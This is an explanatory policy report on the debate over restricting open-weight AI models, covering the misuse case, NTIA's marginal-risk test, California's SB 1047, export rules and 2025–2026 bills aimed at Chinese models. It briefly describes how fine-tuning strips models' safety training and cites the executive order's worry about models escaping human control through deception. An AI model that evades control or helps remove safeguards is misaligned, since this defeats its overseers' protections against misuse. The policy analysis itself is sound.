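# The shift from misuse to competition with China as the reason for restricting open-weight AI models

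## What are open-weight models, and what is the dispute about?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters, and other people can use the model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether the law should limit the open release of the most capable models, and on what grounds. Until 2025, those who wanted limits mostly argued that criminals or terrorists might misuse a capable model to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Since then, more of the proposals in Washington have cited China, whose developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Some supporters of open release suspect that those who want limits are seeking the same restrictions as before but giving a new reason.

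### Weights, services and source code

A language model produces text by running its input through a long series of calculations. Its weights are the numbers that determine the results of those calculations, and training adjusts them, using very large amounts of text, until the output is useful. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review that more than 100 experts helped prepare (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, so anyone who has the file can use the model without having paid to train it, although the largest models still need specialised hardware to run.

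Developers can give outsiders access to a model without releasing its weights. Some offer only an app, such as a chatbot. Others let programmers send requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API), and a few let customers use the API to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. In all these arrangements, the weights stay on machines that the developer or its partner controls, so the provider can watch for suspicious requests, refuse them, close an account or change the model. When someone downloads the weights and runs the model on a private computer or a rented server, the developer can't see how it is used.

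The difference matters especially for Chinese models. A person who types into the app of DeepSeek, a developer based in Hangzhou, sends that text to DeepSeek, but a company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers does not have to send its documents to China. For this reason, Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology whose view appears in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, argued that safety depends on who owns and operates the server. Her argument addresses the worry about data but leaves open whether the weights themselves contain flaws.

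Many people call open-weight models "open source", but the two differ. Open-source software comes with human-readable code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Meta also attached licence restrictions to its Llama models, while Alibaba and DeepSeek moved in 2025 to licences that allow almost any use, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of Chinese open-weight models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025).

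Much of the case for openness nevertheless rests on the comparison with software. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, July 24, 2026), an industry letter, opens with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, whose successors' code now supports most of the internet and many US military systems. Microsoft organised the letter, and 235 companies and organisations signed it, by the count in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories argue that a broad community can examine open-weight models, find their weaknesses and build safeguards. The analogy holds well for cost and for freedom to build. It holds less well for inspection, because a programmer can find a faulty line by reading source code but can learn very little from reading a model's billions of numbers. Outsiders mostly study a model by testing how it behaves. Having the weights helps them considerably,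 because they can run any test they like and retrain the model to see what changes.

### Why a developer cannot take a release back

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, no one can recall every copy. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle to casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else has stored. If an open-weight model has a fault, its developer can only publish a better version and hope that users switch, whereas the operator of a closed model can correct the fault for every customer at once.

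On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American developer of closed models, that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). They stayed offline for 18 days. No government could have taken a model offline if its weights were already on thousands of private machines, which alarms people who fear misuse. But *Model Panic*, an essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that customers abroad will avoid American technology that an official can switch off and will use Chinese weights instead.

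Safeguards are just as hard to enforce after release. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with a cyberattack, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples. They can also delete any separate code that blocks harmful requests. Özcan and colleagues add that users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model to an ordinary task. Licence terms offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

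Researchers are working on models that resist such tampering. One method is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may reduce some useful abilities. They are uncertain how well any of these methods would withstand real attackers. Closed models also have weaknesses. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes a newsletter on open models, notes in *6 months to live for open models* (2026) that people keep finding ways around the safeguards on APIs, and that outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos while it was still in a restricted trial. The operator of a closed model can at least respond to a breach, an option that developers give up when they publish the weights.

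### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can transfer much of the other model's ability at low cost. DeepSeek, for example, has distilled its R1 model, which has 671 billion parameters and solves problems by writing out its reasoning step by step. To distil R1, a developer gives it a large set of problems, collects its written reasoning and answers, and trains a much smaller model to produce the same text. DeepSeek released a set of such models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Meinhardt and colleagues note that these models cost less to run than R1.

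The method needs only the larger model's outputs, so a rival can use it even on a closed model by buying enough answers through an API and training on them. American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. The technique itself is ordinary, and the signatories of the July letter urged policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation, in a passage that Willison quotes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later in the company's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He agreed that targeted legal and commercial measures should deal with the problem, but called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale" operations, which in his view let China build better models than its chip supply would otherwise allow.

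### Where a restriction can act

A government that wants to limit open-weight models can restrict the developers who publish them, the people and firms that use or host them, or the inputs used to train them.

Rules for developers apply before release, while the developer still controls the weights. A law might require tests for dangerous abilities and forbid or delay the publication of a model that fails them. Anthropic supports mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports a milder rule. If open models caught up with closed ones, there would be a waiting period of fixed length so that defenders could use a new model before its weights became public. Such rules bind only developers within a government's reach. The US government cannot easily stop a company in China from publishing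 weights, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, with the Chinese government taking part.

Rules for users and hosts reach further in one respect, because they can cover a foreign model once it arrives in the United States. A government could forbid American companies to run certain models, or hold cloud providers liable for offering them. In July 2026 officials were reportedly considering trade block-lists, security warnings and an executive order, according to *Openness Made All of This Possible*, a statement by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also described sanctions as "on the table". But these rules only bind people who obey the law, so a criminal could still download the model from a server abroad. Lambert and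 Amodei, who agree on little else, agree on this point.

Controls on inputs restrict what developers use to build future models, mainly advanced chips, the equipment to make them, and the outputs of other companies' models. The United States began restricting the most powerful chips in October 2022. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a further rule of January 13, 2025, which covered both chips and the weights of certain closed models but left out any model whose weights were already public. Tighter controls can slow the development of the next Chinese model, but they don't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

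### Conditional openness, and the fear it meets

Many participants in the debate hold some form of what can be called conditional openness. They would restrict open release only for models above a misuse threshold, meaning a stated level of dangerous capability. Amodei's statement for Anthropic calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Özcan and colleagues develop the idea into a series of tiers, in which a developer opens a model further as evidence accumulates that the risks are manageable. Some on the open side have made similar arguments. At a June 2026 meeting on a government programme for frontier models, a representative of the American open-model company Reflection AI asked for exemptions based on what a model can do, according to news coverage that Lambert quotes.

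The two sides' stated positions are close. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* argues that almost everyone wants great care with models that could design new weapons of mass destruction, and attributes the dispute to a breakdown of trust over how many procedures to write into law now.

Many advocates of open release distrust the stated criterion for restriction because they fear that another will replace it once a model fails to meet it or it stops persuading people. Suppose tests show that an open-weight model adds little to what a terrorist could already do with a closed model or a search engine. Someone who wanted limits only because of terrorism should then worry less. If that person instead starts to talk about dependence on China or copied technology, an advocate of openness will conclude that passing the test gained nothing and that passing the next one won't either.

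Lambert, who has watched "many waves" of rhetoric against open models since 2022, gives a recent version of this fear. In July 2026 he saw two separate problems, distillation and the arrival of very capable open models, merging into a single case for a ban. He also expects any capability threshold to rise more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed models are easier to secure and partly because their makers lobby better. One commentator quoted in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) suspected a commercial motive, arguing that the heads of American laboratories would hardly lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat.

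Amodei denies this. He writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that banning American businesses from using them would shield US AI companies from competition without addressing either of his main concerns, authoritarian military power and misuse. Amodei is an interested party, so his denial is weak evidence. But the commercial explanation does not fit every company. OpenAI also earns its money from closed models, yet it added its name to the July letter defending open weights.

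Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) contains a point in favour of each side. He expects that some open-weight models will soon stop being harmless, since the industry foresees dangerous hacking abilities in them within a year. A promise to leave harmless models alone may then protect few of the best ones. He also finds that most AI safety organisations, which advocates of openness often blame for the pressure, have stayed neutral, while parts of the Trump administration lean against open weights because of China. If the people who warned about misuse are largely different from those who now warn about China, the fact that one argument followed the other does not show that anyone changed their criterion for restricting models.

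### The question

Two Chinese releases made the issue urgent. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which performed comparably to a leading OpenAI model on several benchmarks. The release caused the chip maker Nvidia to lose more value in one day than any company had before on the US stock market. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day the model replaced Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard. Moonshot released its weights publicly on July 27.

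Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese by 2026. A capability-based rule treats a model according to what tests show it can do, and an origin-based rule treats it according to the country or company it comes from. Both rules would cover many of the strongest open-weight models of that year, so a person's support for restricting Kimi K3 does not reveal whether their reason is its capabilities or its origin.

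The central question is how the argument about competition with China relates to the earlier argument about misuse. The China argument may be a pretext, used by people who would demand restrictions anyway. It may be a separate national security argument with its own evidence, in which case it would apply to a Chinese model that terrorists could not use but not to a dangerous model from California. Or the answer may vary by speaker, with some officials and companies holding a long-standing view about China and others using whichever argument is currently persuasive.

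## What grounds were given for restriction before DeepSeek?

In 2023 and 2024, American officials who considered limits on open-weight models mostly asked whether the models would help someone build a weapon or attack computer networks. They were already worried about China, but mainly because its companies and armed forces could download American models. The reports, bills and rules of those years record the tests officials said they would apply, so they are the baseline for judging what came later. Their findings about what models could do are out of date, because the systems of 2024 were far weaker than those of 2026.

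### The misuse case

The case for restriction started from the claim that some models could have dangerous capabilities. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that defined "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly useful models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Such a model might make it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws in powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception.

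Biden also ordered a study of what should happen when developers publish the weights of such models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, conducted it. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), sets out the misuse case in detail.

The next step in the argument was that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. NTIA accepted that people also bypass the safeguards on closed models, but the operators of those models have defences that do not work reliably on public weights. Reversing the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 cost less than $200, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The executive order allowed for this, so a developer's safeguards did not exempt a model from being classed as dual-use.

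A developer cannot recall published weights, so a government that waits for proof of harm will act too late. Supporters of restriction therefore wanted the most capable models tested before release, and the weights kept private if a model exceeded a misuse threshold.

The case for restriction depended on three claims, that a model had dangerous abilities, that its safeguards could be removed after release, and that its weights could not be recalled. If a model has no dangerous abilities, removing its safeguards exposes nothing. If safeguards survived release, dangerous abilities would matter less, and if developers could withdraw weights, officials could wait and see. In 2024 there was good evidence that safeguards could be removed and weights could not be recalled, but poor evidence that models had dangerous abilities. NTIA reported that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with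 weapons of mass destruction than the internet already did. It added that getting information might not be the hardest part, since an attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

NTIA worried more about future models, especially any that were trained on confidential weapons-related data or were much better at multi-step reasoning. It singled out biological design tools, which are AI models that help scientists design DNA sequences and the like, because they could produce something new, while a chatbot mostly repeats what someone has already written. The agency was unsure about cyberattacks, since attackers could already get free hacking tools. It thought the largest near-term effect might be more convincing phishing, in which a criminal tricks people into giving up passwords.

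A misuse threshold limits regulators as well as developers. It implies that anyone may publish a model below the threshold without asking permission, and that the developer's nationality is irrelevant, because a terrorist gets the same help from a model whether it comes from Hangzhou or California. It also gives regulators and developers a way to settle disputes, since they can test the model. Advocates of open release had good reason to value these limits on regulators, though officials could redefine the threshold.

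### Marginal risk

A dangerous person who uses a model might have been able to do almost as much harm without it. NTIA therefore tried to measure marginal risk, the harm that releasing a model adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

Suppose 1,000 people want to break into hospital computers. With search engines, free hacking tools and existing models, 20 of them would succeed. A developer then trains a better model. If it offers the model only through an API, with refusals and monitoring, 22 people succeed. If it publishes the weights, 30 succeed, because they can remove the refusals and nobody monitors their use. All 30 may have used the new model, but publishing the weights adds only 8 break-ins, because 22 people would have succeeded after a closed release.

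Now suppose another developer has already published an equally capable model. The 30 break-ins will happen anyway, so forbidding the first developer's release would prevent none of them.

These numbers are invented, but NTIA required these comparisons. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from smaller models and ordinary technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights that were already public. NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits, so the calculation should also include the hospitals that use the new model to find and repair their own weak points.

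When a foreign developer publishes a model as capable as the best American one, the misuse case for restricting the American one mostly disappears, because the risk of releasing a model is judged against weights that are already public. NTIA listed this as a drawback of national restrictions, noting that the risks would persist whatever the United States did if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them.

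Looking at marginal risk can also hide a cumulative increase. If each new model adds 2 break-ins to the total, no single release looks serious, but ten releases add 20. A test that compares each model only with the last one might never block a release, whereas a fixed capability threshold eventually would. NTIA did not address this case directly, but it warned that the existence of unsafe open models does not make it wise to publish another.

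### What evidence would have justified a restriction

In July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments, NTIA published a report advising the government not to restrict open weights at that time. It judged the evidence too weak to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended monitoring instead and described what officials should watch.

For each danger, such as help with biological weapons, the government was to choose measurable indicators, set a threshold for each and prepare possible responses. Some indicators would give early warning through tests on the best closed models, which were usually ahead of open ones. NTIA expected open models to match them within months or years, and called this delay the "policymaking runway". If open models usually caught up within a year, officials would have about a year after a closed model acquired a dangerous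 ability to decide what to do.

Crossing a threshold would not automatically lead to a ban. Officials were to consider intervening when the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, and NTIA wanted "significant evidence of risk" before any limit on access to models. Officials were also to ask whether another measure would work better. If the danger was a physical weapon, for example, controlling the materials might do more good than controlling the weights.

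NTIA acknowledged weaknesses in the plan. Most research examined models that were already public, so the evidence needed to stop a release might appear only afterward. The government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks. Simple measures of size were also going out of date. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was too small to meet the executive order's definition, beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several tests. Still, the report took a position that could be checked against later events. Anyone who accepted it should have supported restriction when tests showed a large marginal danger, and opposed it otherwise.

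### California's SB 1047

California's legislators tried to write a threshold into law with *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Senator Scott Wiener sponsored and both chambers passed at the end of August 2024. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computational operations. A company that fine-tuned such a model would have taken on the duties of a developer if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million doing so. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model Meta released that year, would not have been covered. *The Open-Weight Paradox* gives its training compute as about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38 percent of the threshold.

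The bill used size to determine who had duties, but those duties concerned harm. Before releasing a covered model, a developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included comparable damage from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime.

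The legislators built marginal risk into these definitions. They excluded harms that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms that involved the model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the result.

The bill had no separate rules for open-weight models. It made some allowance for their developers, who had to be able to shut down only the copies they still controlled, and it reserved a seat for the open-source community on the nine-member board that would approve future thresholds. But the duty of care was harder for an open developer to meet. It extended to "derivatives", which included unmodified copies as well as many altered ones, and the developer had to explain how its tests accounted for later modifications, such as the removal of safeguards. A company could argue that refusals and monitoring made a dangerous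 model safe behind an API, but not if it wanted to publish the model. The bill would therefore have been a greater burden on open release, on the same grounds as the misuse argument.

The bill's compute and cost limits were also less generous to developers than a true capability threshold. An earlier draft included a "limited duty exemption" for a developer who could give reasonable assurance that a model would not come close to having a hazardous capability, even after modification. Amendments to remove the exemption were proposed in a California State Assembly committee, and the final bill did not contain it. A developer above the limits could still have published a model that passed every test, but would have had to write a safety protocol and hire an outside auditor every year.

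Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that the bill's thresholds for cost and computation were the wrong test. He said that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as those the bill covered, or more dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. He and Wiener both saw dangerous models as the problem and agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but they disagreed about how to identify such models. Newsom mentioned neither open-weight models nor China, so the veto is no evidence that he accepted the case for openness.

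### The AI Diffusion Rule

The federal government adopted its own threshold in the last week of Biden's presidency. On January 13, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, announced what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule set new limits on the sale of advanced chips and required a licence to send certain closed weights abroad, according to the bureau's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). The controls on weights applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule used computation as a proxy for capability, as the 2023 executive order had, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a commentary by the law firm Jenner & Block.

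Published weights needed no licence, whatever the model's size. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet from the same day, said that the rule did not inhibit publication "in any way". A developer might need a licence to send its weights to one company in India, and would probably not get it, but could put the same weights on a public website without one.

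Part of the reason was legal. Export regulations do not cover published technology, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, so the new controls could not easily reach open weights. The Bureau also judged that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". *The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes this wording from the official text. LessWrong's moderators rejected that essay for relying on a language model, so its quotations deserve some caution, but the law firms and the government's own announcements confirm the exemption itself.

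A further provision applied the logic of marginal risk to closed models, exempting any above the limit that were less powerful than the best open model. The Bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a weaker closed model when a stronger one was available to everyone. If a developer published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, the limit for closed models would have risen to that level, loosening the controls on them.

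The government gave up little by exempting open-weight models when the rule came out. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) reported that no known open-weight model exceeded 10²⁶ operations. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), no existing model met the threshold, so the controls on closed weights had no immediate target either. The exemption reflected officials' view of the open models available in January 2025, and the word "currently" left them free to reach a different conclusion about stronger ones.

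Officials cited both misuse and rivalry. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that malicious actors could use advanced models for biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would help keep the technology from "our foreign adversaries". The rule itself combined the two concerns. The amount of computation determined which models needed a licence, and the recipient's country largely determined who could get one, with favourable treatment for companies based in the United States and close allies.

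On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were to take effect, the Bureau, now under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule. Officials were told not to enforce it, and the Bureau promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

### American weights in Chinese hands

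The concern that American open weights help China was present throughout this period, and the Diffusion Rule was a late example of it. NTIA devoted a chapter to the concern, *Geopolitical Considerations*, in its July 2024 report. The chapter mostly uses the term "countries of concern", which covers China and other rivals.

The chapter starts from the American lead in 2024, when many American open-weight models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. A Chinese company could therefore download an American model, save the cost of training its own and spend the money on products. Its engineers could also study how the model worked. The think tank CNAS told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to build their own models, which performed similarly.

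NTIA listed possible military uses of open-weight models, from target recognition to the control of drone swarms, and noted that the American developer would not know about them. It also saw a conflict between releasing weights openly and limiting chip exports, since a rival that could download a finished American model would need the chips less.

NTIA was less sure how much this mattered, and called the marginal effect of open models on foreign military research "unknown". OpenAI had told the agency that it had caught state-linked hackers using its models and could not have disrupted them if it had published the weights. This supports the view that closed models are easier to police. But NTIA pointed out that the incident also suggests rivals will use closed American models even when open ones are available, so withholding the weights would not cut them off entirely.

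The same chapter also makes a geopolitical case for openness, so competition with China already supplied arguments on both sides in 2024. If American models were free to download, other countries might build on them and have less reason to develop their own or adopt a rival's. NTIA thought this would help the United States set international norms. It also thought developing countries with access to American models might use models from countries of concern less, "if at all".

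In May 2024 a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced the ENFORCE Act, which would have given the Commerce Department clearer authority to require licences for exports of AI systems. The bill's stated aim was to stop foreign adversaries from exploiting American AI, but it provisionally defined the systems it covered by their capabilities. That definition resembled the one in Biden's executive order, which referred to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill that month, but Congress never passed it.

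The outbound argument gained a concrete example in November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They had fine-tuned the model on 100,000 records of military dialogue and hoped to use the chatbot for planning, simulation and command decisions. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, researchers at a state aviation company had also used Llama 2 in work on electronic warfare. Meta's licence prohibited such uses.

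The episode shows that researchers with military ties experimented with American weights, but not that the Chinese armed forces put ChatBIT into service or that Llama gave them something they could not have had otherwise. The researchers had built ChatBIT on a small model from 2023, and by September 2024 Alibaba had published a 72-billion-parameter model that beat Llama 3.1 405B on several tests. Applying NTIA's standard means considering what the researchers would have used if Meta had kept its weights private, and by then that could plausibly have been a Chinese model.

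### What was new in 2025

Officials had discussed China as a reason for restricting open weights before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Their concerns included military use, the effect on chip controls and the contest for influence abroad. The national security argument therefore did not appear only after the misuse argument failed.

Before 2025, critics of open release feared that China would gain from American models, so the natural remedy was to stop American developers from publishing them. That remedy makes sense only while American open models are better than what China can build for itself. Once Chinese developers were publishing some of the strongest open-weight models, an American restriction had less to protect, and critics turned to arguing that Chinese weights create danger or dependence when used in America or by its allies. This claim needs its own evidence, since the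 ChatBIT episode, for example, is no reason to think that an American hospital should avoid a Chinese model.

The remedies changed along with the reason for restriction. SB 1047 and the Diffusion Rule identified models by the computation used to train them, and NTIA wanted thresholds based on danger. None of them set a stricter standard for models made by Chinese companies, as some measures proposed from 2025 on would.

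The earlier record is also evidence against the simplest version of the pretext theory. The Biden administration could have cited misuse or competition with China, but it declined to restrict open weights in July 2024 and again in January 2025. Officials who wanted restrictions regardless of the evidence would have had little reason to hold back. Legal obstacles may partly explain the administration's restraint, since export law exempts published technology and some commenters on NTIA's study argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. But NTIA could have asked Congress for new powers, and it recommended monitoring because it found the evidence insufficient.

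## What have governments proposed since January 2025, and for what stated reasons?

Since January 2025, members of Congress have introduced a series of bills against Chinese AI, and Trump administration officials have repeatedly considered restrictions. Few of these proposals have taken effect. By early December 2026, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to keep DeepSeek off their systems, and a new rule made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced American chips. But no federal measure stopped an American company from downloading a Chinese model or an American developer from publishing its own weights.

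Some of the people who proposed these measures still worried about misuse. Others worried that a Chinese app or model might pass data to Beijing, spread propaganda or contain hidden flaws. Some wanted to avoid dependence on Chinese suppliers, and some wanted to stop Chinese developers from copying American models through distillation. Others argued mainly that the United States must keep its economic and military lead.

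### The first bills against DeepSeek

President Trump did not at first treat Chinese open weights as a threat. In January 2025 he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had led to NTIA's study of marginal risk. When a reporter asked whether DeepSeek endangered national security, he said no and called its cheaper technology "a very good development". The Internet Governance Project, an internet policy research group, quoted the exchange.

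On January 29, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, the broadest of the bills against Chinese AI. Starting 180 days after enactment, it would ban importing AI technology developed or produced in China and exporting AI technology to China. Anyone who wilfully broke either ban would face criminal penalties under export-control law. The bill would also bar American companies from investing in Chinese AI or doing research with Chinese companies.

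Hawley's bill set no threshold for danger or size. It defines AI to include any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", so it would ban importing a small Chinese translation model as well as DeepSeek's best system. The Internet Governance Project complained that Hawley had dropped "any pretense of risk analysis".

Senator Josh Hawley's stated reason was mostly relative power. In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), a press release from his office, he argued that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would "ultimately be used against the United States". It also called DeepSeek "data-harvesting", which is a complaint about compromise, but the import ban would apply whether or not a model collected anyone's data. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and LegiList,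 a website that tracks legislation, lists no later action.

On February 6, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, proposed the much narrower No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. It would ban federal employees from using the DeepSeek app on government phones and computers. Brown (2025), in *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices*, compared it to the existing ban on TikTok. The sponsors said the Chinese government could use the app for surveillance and misinformation, according to ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices*. They also cited research linking DeepSeek's code to the Chinese Communist Party. These reasons apply more to the app than to the model's weights, which an agency could run on its own servers.

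A third proposal, the No Adversarial AI Act, also covered model weights. Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters announced it on June 25 with members of the House committee on competition with China. Akin's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) lists the adversaries under the act as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) contains a rule based purely on origin. A federal council would have 60 days to list all AI that a foreign adversary had produced or developed, and would update the list at least every 180 days. The bill also counts as an adversary entity any company in which people or firms from adversary countries hold a 20 percent stake. An owner could get a model off the list only by showing that no adversary had produced it, not by passing a security test or running the model in the United States.

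The bill would require agency heads only to "review and consider" removing AI on the list. They could make exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism, counterintelligence and critical missions. To do so, they would have to give written notice to the White House budget office and two congressional committees. They would not need approval from Congress and the budget office, although MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that they would.

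Its House sponsors gave several reasons. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the committee, described AI as the central technology of "a new Cold War" and accused the Chinese Communist Party of stealing and subverting. CDO Magazine reported that the sponsors also warned against letting hostile governments put code into sensitive systems or handle government data. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, announced at the same time that he was planning an "AGI Safety Act". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that could do most of the thinking people do at work. So at least one sponsor was worried about the dangers of advanced AI in general as well as about China.

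### What the administration considered in 2025

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) recounts that officials described a race with China for "global dominance" and proposed to win it by removing regulations that slowed American companies. The plan also supported American open-weight models, partly to spread American technology abroad. NTIA had made a similar argument a year earlier. Competition with China was still a reason to publish weights as well as to restrict them.

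Other officials were drafting restrictions that year. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, published in July 2026, describes four ideas that the administration considered and dropped:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which exports of American technology need a licence.
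- The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered an advisory about threats from Chinese laboratories, which would in practice have discouraged American companies from using their models.
- The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
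- In the summer, Commerce circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over technology supply chains against Chinese open-weight models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation rejected all four proposals, according to Axios. Axios relied on two unnamed people close to the administration, one of them plainly hostile to the bans, and neither the White House nor Commerce responded to its questions. Someone who leaks a dropped draft may want to discredit it or revive it, so the account is better evidence that the proposals existed than of how close they came to adoption. It also says little about why they were made. The hosting order suggests security concerns, because a company could have complied by making the model secure, but Axios reports no reason for the Entity List proposal.

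If the account is right, parts of the government wanted to act against Chinese open weights at least a year before Kimi K3, so the debate of July 2026 is harder to explain as a sudden response to one model.

### The ban that became law

Congress passed its first restrictions on DeepSeek in the annual defence bill, which became law in December 2025. Section 1532 bars the Defense Department from using any AI model from DeepSeek or from companies linked to its funder, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, according to Kraus (2026), *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the department had 30 days to remove the models and its contractors may not use them in work for the department, but the secretary can grant case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research. Section 6604 is narrower and effectively bans the DeepSeek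 app from national security systems in the intelligence agencies.

Sources differ on how far section 1532 extends beyond DeepSeek. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a ban that also covers systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Kraus reads the section as requiring the secretary only to consider guidance on other companies from adversary countries. On his reading, the Pentagon could keep using models from Alibaba or Moonshot unless the secretary decided otherwise.

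Both provisions apply to the government as a customer. After they took effect, a bank, a hospital or a software company with no defence contracts could still use every DeepSeek model.

### Distillation and the memo of April 2026

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models through distillation. He wrote in a memo that the government would help American companies identify and defend against the campaigns, and would look for ways to punish those responsible. China's foreign ministry called the charges groundless, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*.

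In the same week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously supported a bill from Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican. It would create a process for identifying foreign actors that extract "key technical features" from closed American models and punishing them, including with sanctions. Huizenga called such extraction theft and economic coercion. He also said American models had "transformative cyber capabilities" that China must not obtain.

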